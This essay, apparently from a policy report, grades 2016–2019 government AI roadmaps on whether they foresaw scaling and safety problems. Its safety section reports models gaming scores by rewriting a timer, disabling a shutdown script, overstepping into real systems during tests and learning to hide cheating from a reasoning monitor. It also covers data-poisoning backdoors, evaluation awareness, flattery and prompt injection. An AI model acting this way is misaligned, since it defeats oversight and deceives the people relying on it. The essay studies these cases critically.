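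The CCC's workshops ended in January 2019, before GPT-2 and Sutton's essay appeared, but the organisers did not circulate a full draft until May, so they had time to add a paragraph about them. Kaplan's paper came out less than six months after the roadmap was published, and research on scaling then grew quickly. By April 2021, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) could cite separate papers on scaling laws for language models, for other generative models and for transferring skills between tasks.

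### What they wrote about computing power and data

The 2016 task force recognized that deep learning's revival was "directly tied to progress in GPU-based hardware technology", meaning graphics processors. It also explained that the neural networks of the 1960s could solve only very simple problems, and that complex ones became feasible after hardware improved and researchers adapted their algorithms to it. It called for chips better suited to AI, and for methods that could learn from little data when big datasets weren't available, but it did not ask what another ten years of faster hardware might make possible.

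The section headed "Developing scalable AI systems" is about teams of AI systems that plan together, and about keeping such a team working when one member or a communications link fails. It does not forecast scaling. Its topic looks better now than it did a few years ago, because companies have built teams of AI agents. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead model directing several others did 90% better than a single model on its internal test of research tasks. But it also found that the amount of text the models processed explained 80% of the variation in results on a public test of web research, so much of the benefit of a team seems to come from using more computing power. Anthropic's team also had a central planner, whereas the task force had favoured teams without one.

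Gil and Selman paid more attention to what companies were doing. They wrote that the technology industry had "compiled and leveraged massive resources", including datasets, knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), special-purpose computers and large numbers of engineers, and concluded that universities needed comparable resources. Yet their technical priorities favored methods that would need fewer resources. They hoped that better models of cause and effect would reduce "the need for brute-force training and large quantities of labeled data".

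The contributors came closest to foreseeing modern AI when they discussed how networks represent information. They noted that engineers could take a network trained to recognise everyday objects, retrain its last layer or two, and use it on medical images. They also noted that word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers, were useful for many language tasks. They then wrote that it was "unclear how to move from these two cases to general approaches". This was the right question to raise, but they overlooked an answer for language that Google had published ten months earlier. Its developers had trained a network called BERT once on ordinary text and then adapted it to many tasks with little further training.

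Neither the 2016 task force's document nor the CCC's foresaw scaling, even though the CCC had much better evidence. China's State Council came slightly closer when it asked for clusters that could support "large-scale training", and a few forecasters outside government expected computing power to drive progress.

### How much of the progress scaling explains

The planners mostly asked for new methods, so they would look much wiser if methods had mattered more than scale. Ho and colleagues found that new methods did matter a good deal, halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

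In a November 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT started from an estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested many of the individual improvements in small models and reviewed published results for others, but together these accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing older networks with the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. In a small training run in 2017, the transformer would have looked like a modest improvement. When a method helps substantially only at scale, its contribution can't be separated from that of computing power.

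Two models from early 2025 show the limits of making models bigger. In February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest chat model. It scored 37% on a difficult American mathematics exam, while a smaller OpenAI model trained to reason at length scored 87%. A month earlier, DeepSeek had used this second kind of training, reinforcement learning, to raise its base model's score on the same exam from 16% to 71% without enlarging the network. DeepSeek later put the cost of the reasoning stage for its R1 model at about $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for the final training run of the underlying model.

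Companies soon began to scale this stage too. In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues reported reinforcement learning experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They could predict the results of a long run from its early part, but the gains followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off.

The broadest comparison is from February 2026, when Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the leading models, the computing power used in training explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, methods mattered much more, and one company could produce two models whose efficiency differed by a factor of 40. Companies often keep their training figures secret, so these results rest partly on estimates.

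Scaling therefore looks like the largest cause of progress, but not a sufficient one. The planners were right that AI would need new ideas, but they mostly wanted ideas that would reduce the need for computing power. The ideas that worked best, the transformer and large-scale reinforcement learning, instead turned more computing power into better performance, as Sutton would have expected.

### Directions that got too much weight

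The clearest case is **knowledge repositories**, which Gil and Selman thought could "fuel the next wave of knowledge-powered AI innovations". They estimated that everyday cultural knowledge came to about a billion facts. Their optimism about repositories was common among leading researchers. In NITRD's *AI RFI Responses* (2018), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence counted knowledge graphs among the field's advances. Language models later learned most of this everyday cultural knowledge from text.

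The verdict could change, because one repository has become very useful. Mathlib is a free library of more than 200,000 theorems that volunteers have written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A repository works especially well in mathematics because a checker can reject any false statement. If engineers or biologists could build an equally strict checker, the roadmap's five pages on repositories might turn out to be about right.

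The contributors also gave too much weight to **hand-designed integration**. They expected developers to list the abilities a system needed, such as planning or memory, and then choose and connect a component for each. Today's leading models handle language, images and reasoning in one network. Gil and Selman did include "homogenous, non-modular systems" among the possible designs.

With AI agents, developers are again building systems from components. They connect a model to search engines, databases and programs that run code, often through a common standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. But the model usually selects which tool to use and when, whereas the contributors wanted a science of designing that control. If agents start to gain more from the software around the model than from better models, this part of the roadmap will deserve more credit.

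**Learning from little data** is harder to judge. The 2016 task force pointed out that a Go master plays a few thousand games, while a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as Google DeepMind's program had. Gil and Selman wanted systems that could learn from one or a few examples. Language models could do this only after training on an enormous amount of text. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times the number of words a child hears by age 12.

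The planners were therefore wrong about the quickest way to get useful systems, but nobody has solved the problem they described, and it may become more urgent. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Training on model-written text and on problems with checkable answers has eased the shortage. If those methods stop working, learning from less data will be the obvious alternative.

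**Brain-inspired chips** have the weakest record. These "neuromorphic" processors imitate the way neurons send signals, and they were the task force's only example of hardware that might beat graphics processors. The task force also predicted that specialised AI hardware, "including neuromorphic processors", would become widely available through online services. The prediction about specialised hardware came true in February 2018, when Google began to rent out its own AI chips, which it had announced five months before the plan appeared. Neuromorphic chips are still mostly research equipment, so we give the forecast a capability mark of 0.5. Gil and Selman made a similar choice, citing a 2014 paper on a neuromorphic chip from IBM in their one sentence on hardware designed for neural networks. Neuromorphic chips use very little electricity, so they could still matter if electricity becomes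 the main limit on AI, but they would first have to run the kinds of network that people want.

### Directions that got too little weight

Both groups thought of data mainly as something people had to label, and the task force complained about the human effort this took. It mentioned unsupervised learning, but its examples were sorting data into clusters and spotting anomalies, neither of which would lead a reader to expect a machine that can write an essay. Gil and Selman treated the cost of labels as a central obstacle to machine learning, although BERT and GPT-2 had already learned a great deal from unlabeled text.

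They barely considered **generative models** either. By 2016 neural networks could produce small, blurry pictures of faces and bedrooms, but the federal plan has no heading on systems that generate text or images. The CCC's contributors did write that AI was playing a growing part in producing content, but their examples were machine translation and "predictive text entry", which suggests the next word on a phone. GPT-2 was doing much the same task, predicting the next word, with far more text and computing power.

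The roadmaps did better on **concentration in a few companies**. The task force warned that progress would suffer if only "a few entities" held valuable data and resources. It also wrote that barriers to new companies were "extremely low" in narrow areas of AI, thanks to free software and rented computers. Barriers are still low for anyone building a product on a downloaded model, but no longer for anyone developing the most capable models. Stanford University's AI Index put the computing cost of the first transformer, in 2017, at under $1,000 and that of GPT-4 at nearly $80 million. In 2024, companies produced about 90% of the notable models on its list.

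The CCC's contributors saw this problem clearly, since many of their colleagues had left for industry. They expected companies to get ahead through private data and large engineering teams, and put less weight on the cost of training. The open Chinese models could still weaken the leaders' position, but few universities could afford to train those models either.

### Does the public-goods defence work?

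The 2016 task force could answer most of these criticisms by saying that it never tried to describe the whole field. The National Science and Technology Council wanted federal money to go to public goods, whose benefits no single company can capture. Scaling is nearly the opposite, because a company can keep a large model on its own computers and charge for access. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, scaling laws also "de-risk investments" in such models, because developers can estimate how much better a larger one will be before they pay for it.

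This is a good defence of the decision not to build giant models, but it doesn't apply to all the work that scaling involved. Companies had little reason to supply large text collections that anyone could inspect, or computing power for independent researchers. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers finished BLOOM, an open language model about the size of GPT-3. They trained it on a French public supercomputer with a grant worth roughly €3 million. Outsiders could study how BLOOM worked and what it had learned from, though it was not the best model of its time. If officials had expected scaling, they could have planned projects like this years earlier.

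The defence is much weaker for the forecast, because officials also have to predict which public projects industry's products will make redundant. To take invented figures, suppose an agency is considering a $100 million repository of common-sense facts that would be worth $300 million if nothing replaces it and $50 million if language models learn the same facts from text. If officials put the chance of replacement at 10%, the expected value is $275 million and they should fund it. At 90%, the expected value falls to $75 million, which is less than the repository would cost, so they should not. The decision therefore depends on a forecast about language models, even though the agency never considers paying for one.

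This defence is even weaker for the CCC roadmap. Gil and Selman addressed companies as well as the government, and their milestones describe what AI systems will do, whoever builds them. They also wrote that advertising and product recommendations drove most AI research in industry. Readers who believed this had little reason to expect companies to spend billions of dollars on general-purpose language models.

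## Whether the roadmaps foresaw the safety problems

The planners who overlooked scaling gave safety plenty of space. Together with ethics, trust and security, it got more headings in the 2016 federal plan than any other subject. But planners can foresee a safety problem to very different degrees, and it helps to separate three levels:

1. **Naming.** The planners mention the topic.
2. **Mechanism.** They explain how the harm would come about, well enough for an engineer to recognise it years later.
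3. **Money.** Their government funds research early enough to help, which here means before the problem appears in AI systems that companies sell or are about to sell.

Naming a topic takes one sentence. Describing a mechanism takes expertise, and paying for research usually means that some other project goes without.

### Strategy 4 of the 2016 plan

Strategy 4 of NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) covers safety and security. The task force began with four reasons why AI systems can be unsafe, and cited a 2015 presentation on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous machines as its source:

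- **Complex and uncertain environments.** Designers can't test every situation a system will meet, and may never have thought of some of them.
- **Emergent behaviour.** A system that keeps learning after its release may come to behave in ways that are hard to predict.
- **Goal misspecification.** Human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the intended one.
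- **Human-machine interactions.** People respond to a system in different ways, and their responses can make it more or less safe.

Two months later, OpenAI published an example of goal misspecification. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat would have to race well to score. Instead, the program circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

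The task force also described deliberate attacks. An attacker could contaminate a system's training data, modify its algorithms, or subtly change an object so that the system misidentifies it. For example, someone could wear a prosthetic to fool face recognition.

The last paragraph of Strategy 4 is about long-term safety. It starts from the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and asks for research on four safeguards: 

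- self-monitoring, to check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals
- confinement, to stop a system from getting out while people are evaluating it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend
- value frameworks that provably survive self-modification

Two proposals in Strategy 3, on ethics, belong with these. One was to pair each working AI system with a separate monitor that judges whether its actions are legal and ethical. The other was to build training datasets with examples of the preferred behaviour in difficult moral cases.

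### Where the topics came from

Most of these ideas were already circulating. A footnote to Strategy 4 cites four works, including two research agendas. One of these, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, accompanied an open letter of January 2015. It divided safety into verification (did engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security (can an outsider manipulate it?) and control (can people fix it if it turns out wrong?). Strategy 4 covers roughly the same topics.

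Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, four months before the plan. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might damage its surroundings while pursuing its goal, cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, or try something dangerous while learning. It might also fail in a building unlike the one it trained in. The fifth problem, **scalable oversight**, is how to supervise a system that does more work than people have time to check.

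The White House had also asked the public for advice, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of the responses. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on long-term AI risk and submitted its own response, so its selection may lean towards that subject. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four "shovel ready" topics: scalable oversight, value learning, reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) and interruptibility (removing any incentive for a system to resist being stopped). Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers tackle value alignment before serious problems occurred. MIRI's Andrew Critch wanted AI researchers to copy computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

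Other groups wanted less alarm about AI. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI came from a misunderstanding, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and debating clubs. AAAI was also sceptical about superintelligence, but it still called safety research urgent and proposed a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering".

The task force used this advice selectively. Value learning is in Strategy 4, and goal misspecification covers reward hacking in general terms. Scalable oversight is missing, although it appears in *Concrete Problems* and in Bostrom's response. This may have been the most damaging omission, because people now have to supervise AI agents that write more code than anyone can read.

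### "Little impact on current policy"

In its companion report of October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the concerns were justified. It recommended working on the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already posed, while funding some research on longer-term ones.

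The argument holds for some problems. Reward gaming in a simulated boat race resembles reward gaming by a programming assistant, so research on the first helps with the second. The argument is weaker for problems that arise only in capable systems. A 2016 image classifier could not recognize a test, so fixing its faults would have taught researchers nothing about evaluation awareness. The right amount of safety spending also depends on whether the fears are justified. An official who expected general AI within ten years would have spent far more than one who expected it in fifty.

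Officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. According to MIRI, the answers fell into three groups: single systems would handle broader and less structured tasks, one method would replace several, or researchers would solve a hard technical problem. The most common example was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. For language, BERT and GPT-2 showed strong hints of the second and third signs before the Council repeated its forecast about general AI in June 2019, and GPT-4 later met the first. Nobody seems to have had the job of checking for these signs.

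### What became of the paragraph

In the 2019 update, officials reprinted the paragraph on long-term safety word for word. Above it they added new material, mostly about attacks on AI systems, in which they admitted that technical solutions to the safety and security problems "remain elusive". They also called for ways to contain AI and for safety methods that would keep up as AI became more capable.

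In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council rewrote Strategy 4, removing the four requests and instead naming "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence and "specification gaming", in which a system learns to meet numerical requirements while avoiding the real task. The council wrote that these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, but did not say what kind. Elsewhere in the strategy, it did ask for metrics for goal alignment, "red teaming" (hiring trusted people to attack a system), and testing methods that could handle very large models.

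The 2023 version describes a more serious danger but proposes less specific research on it. This is odd because by then researchers had working methods for value learning and many documented cases of specification gaming.

### The named problems in 2025 and 2026

**Goal misspecification** is now routine. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast. METR then asked the model ten times whether the user had wanted this, and it answered no each time. The task force foresaw the general problem, but it imagined that a programmer would write the wrong goal into the software. Today's models learn their goals from rewards, so developers may not know what goal a model has learned until it misbehaves.

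**Emergent behaviour** also appeared, but the task force had expected it to come from systems that learn after release. Most chat models stop learning before release, and their surprises come from training. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. About 20% of the time, the model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave people.

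The description of attacks has proved the most accurate. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added documents containing a trigger phrase to language models' training data. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, even when the model was large and had trained on far more clean text.

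**Unforeseen conditions** still cause machines that work well most of the time to fail. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robot taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed, because they were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. The task force would also have recognised how **human responses** matter. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress could become less reliable in long conversations.

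The request for confinement looks especially far-sighted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which a model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's own tests. The Anthropic cases differ from the task force's worry about a system escaping its evaluators, because people had given the models access by mistake and the models were still carrying out their assigned tasks.

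Companies now use monitors much like the one in Strategy 3. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers had one model read another's written reasoning and flag cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of cases, compared with 60% when it was given only the other model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

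**Value learning** succeeded commercially. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A program learned to predict these choices, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward for training a simulated robot. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, without anyone having written a formula for one. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT using the same method along with examples of good answers. This training data was close to the datasets that the task force had proposed.

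**Self-improvement** is under way, with people still involved. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to run a key calculation, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AI also writes much of the code for building the next models. The task force instead pictured a program rewriting itself, and proofs that its values would survive the rewrite are of little use when engineers train a successor from scratch.

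| Problem or request in 2016 | Mechanism described? | Federal money in time? | Evidence from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen conditions | Yes | Yes | Robot taxis stall in a power cut |
| Emergent behaviour | No | No | Flawed code makes a model hostile in general |
| Goal misspecification | Partly | No | Model rewrites the timer |
| Human responses | Partly | Partly | Safeguards weaken in long conversations |
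| Attacks | Yes | Yes | 250 documents corrupt a model |
| Monitoring | Partly | No | Monitors work until training teaches concealment |
| Confinement | Partly | No | Models enter real systems during tests |
| Value learning | Yes | No | Companies use it in chat assistants |
| Safe self-modification | Partly | No | AI helps to build its successors |

The task force named all nine safety problems and described the mechanism well for three. Two of the nine received timely federal funding. Several of these judgements are generous. For example, "emergent behaviour" is so broad that almost any surprise would count as a match.

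### The CCC's milestones on values, control and persuasion

The CCC's 20-year roadmap, where Gil and Selman also set dates for safety, has separate series of milestones for 2024, 2029 and 2034 on human values, users' control of AI, and manipulation. The milestones specify no technical method, so they receive marks only for capability.

| Ladder | 5-year milestone, August 2024 | 5-year milestone, December 2026 | 10-year milestone, December 2026 | 15-year milestone, December 2026 |
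|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human values and social norms | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Users' control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Manipulation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.58** | **0.5** | **0.42** |

The nine ladders with more precise milestones averaged 0.75, 0.92, 0.64 and 0.64 in the same four columns. Three ladders are a small sample, and vague milestones are hard to score, but one would expect this gap if companies had improved AI's capabilities faster than its safety.

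The milestones on **values** progress from taking ethical requirements into account, to weighing conflicting norms, to reasoning broadly about ethics. Models reason about ethics quite well. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas slightly above that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. But good reasoning doesn't guarantee good conduct. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its 2026 incident and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, it frequently said that such an attack would be harmful. The roadmap's milestones mainly cover reasoning, which has proved easier to achieve than good conduct.

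The five-year milestone on **control** was that users could correct an AI system that behaved badly. A user can tell a chat assistant to stop doing something, and it often will, but the correction applies only to that user. Stopping an agent is less certain. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would soon shut its computer down. The model disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in seven. The scenario was artificial and no harm followed, but the result is poor for a milestone due in 2024.

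The last control milestone, set for 2034, is that AI systems notify users of significant changes in their own behaviour. Gil and Selman explained that a system that had worked well might not work the same way after an update. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users. The company had thought the change too subtle to announce.

On **manipulation**, the contributors imagined a robot health coach whose owner uses its charm to sell expensive meal plans. They wanted AI to follow ethical guidelines when trying to persuade people, then to warn users about persuasion by others, and finally to block it. Elsewhere, they set a milestone for AI to generate persuasive arguments from experiences it shared with a user. AI became persuasive before these protections were in place. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in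 which 19 language models discussed political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Assistants do not routinely warn users about other people's persuasion, and a company that earns money from persuasion has little reason to add such warnings.

### China's plan

China's State Council devoted a section of its 2017 plan to what DigiChina translates as an "AI security supervision and evaluation system". The council called for early warning, testing methods, a shared test platform, certification, and oversight of AI from the design of an algorithm to its use. It also called for evaluations of a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability. The focus was employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

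The translation affects how much foresight this shows. In a 2017 comment on DigiChina's analysis of the plan, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security". Wei Dai's version of the section has "AI safety supervision", which sounds much closer to today's concerns. The State Council also listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together. The Chinese term usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation. Wei Dai guessed that here it might mean robots developing values unlike ours, while another reader passed on the suggestion that it meant people losing their jobs to robots. Because the phrase could mean either, it is weak evidence that the State Council predicted misaligned AI.

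The Chinese plan calls for evaluation and control but describes hardly any mechanism. It was strongest on administration, though the binding rules that followed dealt mainly with content, privacy and consumers. In September 2024, seven years after the plan, a national standards committee published a framework that discussed people losing control of AI.

### The critics of 1984

The clearest early warning came from outside government. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published an assessment of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan. They wrote it for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists worried about military uses of their work. Ornstein had helped build the ARPANET, DARPA's precursor to the internet, and Smith and Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

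DARPA had written that defence against nuclear missiles might require almost complete reliance on automated systems, because people could not react fast enough. It conceded in the same passage that the decisions would be complex and unpredictable. The critics thought it was dangerous to rely on automated systems for such decisions. Every computer system rests on its designers' assumptions about the situations it will meet, and may act inappropriately when those assumptions fail. They argued that AI does not remove this limit, so nobody should use it for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. They also feared that the plan would give politicians and the public a false sense of security.

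Smith later illustrated the point with an event from October 1960, when an American radar station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. The equipment met its specification, but the designers had not accounted for the moon in that specification, so more testing against it would not have revealed the mistake.

Other experts were more favourable. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 1985, judged the programme ambitious and perhaps overscheduled "but basically sound". The two assessments don't conflict much, because a research programme can be sound even if armed forces should not rely on its products in a nuclear crisis.

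The DARPA vehicle's trouble with shadows and changing light showed that the critics were right about the mechanism. Their general point was also the first item on the 2016 task force's list of safety challenges, 32 years later. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace how the group's idea of responsible computing changed between 1981 and 1992. The critics reached the first two levels of foresight, but the third required funding, and they had no money to give.

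### What the plans left out

In all three federal plans, Strategy 4 omits or only partly covers five problems that now take up much of safety researchers' time.

The most serious omission is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council asked how much testing would be enough before release, which assumes that more testing brings more assurance. That may not hold if a system behaves better whenever it suspects a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that after they trained o3 to stop secretly breaking rules, the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.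 The model had also become more likely to remark that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Bostrom had described the general danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which AAAI dismissed in its advice to the White House.

The federal plans came close to foreseeing **instructions hidden in inputs**. They covered poisoned training data and altered images, and the 2023 update mentioned manipulated "input data". But a language model can also mistake text it reads for orders from its user. In 2025 security researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private company data without the user clicking anything. Nobody could have described this attack in detail in 2016, when there were no general assistants to attack, but it had been called "prompt injection" for eight months when the update came out in May 2023.

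**Flattery** follows from value learning. A model that learns from people's approval can learn to please them instead of helping them. OpenAI traced its flattering model update partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Goal misspecification arguably covers this problem, but the roadmap's 2023 update does not mention the evidence Anthropic researchers published in December 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them.

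The roadmaps only partly anticipated **misuse by novices**. In 2016 the task force discussed misuse mainly as a source of unfair treatment. The 2023 update called for research on malicious uses, such as faked videos and social media manipulation, and noted that more people without technical training were using AI. It did not connect the two by warning that AI might give an unskilled person an expert's ability to do harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone who apparently could not write the essential parts of ransomware alone had used Claude to develop it and had sold it for $400 to $1,200 a copy.

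The roadmaps omit **competitive pressure** between companies as a safety problem. The planners treated competition as a reason to invest. Yet in 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race in which each team could go faster by taking fewer precautions, and found that more teams, or more knowledge of rivals' progress, could increase the danger. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, subject to conditions that included announcing the change publicly. No technical research programme would have removed this pressure, which may be why research planners left it out. The pressure also affects how many of their other recommendations companies will follow.

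### How much money followed, and when

Private money for safety research came 15 months before the federal plan. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the open letter, gave about $7 million to 37 safety projects, mostly with money from Elon Musk.

Federal agencies moved fairly quickly on threats they could already see. DARPA began its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to make machines that keep learning, such as self-driving vehicles, safe enough to trust. In December 2018, 2.2 years after the 2016 plan, the intelligence agencies' research fund announced the first two programmes on attacks against AI, including one to detect hidden triggers in trained networks. DARPA followed in February 2019 with a programme on systems that resist deception.

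Alignment took much longer. The National Science Foundation seems to have had no programme devoted to the safety of learning systems until 2023, when it set one up with help from Open Philanthropy. It announced the programme's first grants, worth $10.9 million, that October, seven years after the plan and 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. By then federal agencies were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research, so the grants came to about 0.4% of a year's total. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for a new AI safety institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Britain had announced £100 million for a similar body a year earlier.

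These figures understate federal support, because individual researchers had won ordinary grants for related work and some DARPA projects, such as Explainable AI, produced results useful for alignment. A broader definition would also include research on fairness and privacy.

Military and intelligence agencies funded most of the early programmes, which probably influenced the choice of problems. An agency with adversaries will readily fund defences against them, but in 2016 it was no one's mission to address the chance that a company's own product would pursue the wrong goal. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examined the Pentagon's calls for academic research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and described such funding as a form of "enlistment".

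The Council's rule of funding what industry neglects should have favoured safety research, because a company that makes its AI safer bears the whole cost while others get much of the benefit. Safety research fits that rule much better than the knowledge repositories and brain-inspired chips that planners also recommended.

### Were the plans prescient, or was naming a problem free?

In the plans' defense, Strategy 4 was unusual for its time. In 2016, when many experts regarded misaligned AI as science fiction, the White House published a document recommending value learning and confinement during tests. The task force cited *Concrete Problems* within four months of its publication. Official recognition may also have helped in ways not reflected in budgets, by making the subject respectable to young researchers and cautious grant officers. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from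 the influence of the two research agendas.

On the sceptical reading, the task force gave up nothing by including safety. It had no budget to divide, so it never had to choose between confinement and a topic such as robotics, and it could borrow its topics from other people's lists. Officials then reprinted the paragraph on long-term safety in 2019 without reporting any progress in that area, and dropped the paragraph's four requests in 2023, just as they were becoming useful.

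The funding suggests that each reading is right about a different part of Strategy 4. The task force described how attacks work, officials added detail in 2019, and agencies started programmes within about two years, so they appear to have believed the warning. Long-term safety got one paragraph and no dedicated civilian programme for seven years, and a companion report advised that such concerns should hardly affect policy.

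It is also uncertain how much earlier funding would have achieved. OpenAI and DeepMind eventually funded value learning, which made language models more helpful and less likely to produce abuse. But it also led some of them to flatter users, and it made the models much easier to sell, which drew in more investment and sped up the AI race. A federal programme in 2017 might have had the same mixed results. The case for early public money is stronger for scalable oversight and for tests that a model can't recognise as tests, because companies had no product that needed either until several years later.

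## How other forecasts from the same years did

In 2019 the contributors to the 20-year roadmap predicted that personalised conversation with machines was ten years away, but it arrived in about half that time or less. This error counts against them if other people with the same information predicted the timing better, but much less if everyone was surprised. Four kinds of forecast made between 2009 and 2022 allow a comparison: surveys of AI researchers, a Stanford panel's description of life in 2030, contests to predict test scores, and forecasts that individuals published on their own.

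### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, conducted in May and June 2016, a few months before the first federal plan. Each researcher estimated when AI would be able to do some of 32 tasks. The table shows, for eight of the tasks, how long the combined answers predicted it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of success. The years given for successes up to 2023 come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the whole list.

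| Task | Years forecast | First success | Timing ratio | Capability mark, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | July 2019 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 7.8 | September 2022 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | 2021 | About 0.6 | 1 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 | March 2023 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 10 | November 2022 | 0.65 | 1 |
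| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | December 2025 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 5.6 | Not before November 2025 | At least 1.7 | 0.75 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 3 | Not by early 2023 | At least 2.2 | 0 (in 2023) |

The researchers named no methods, so their forecasts have no marks for route. The Putnam date is slightly generous, because Axiom's program solved only eight of the 2025 contest's 12 problems within the exam time. It solved the other four later, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Eight solutions would be worth 80 points out of 120, while the best student scored 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

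Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The surveyed researchers scored 0.21, compared with 0 for perfect foresight and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. They had expected about nine of the tasks to be done by early 2023, and Levermore judged that ten were. Shuffling their dates among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would be done first. They underestimated progress in writing and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics. The 20-year roadmap also overestimated progress in robotics.

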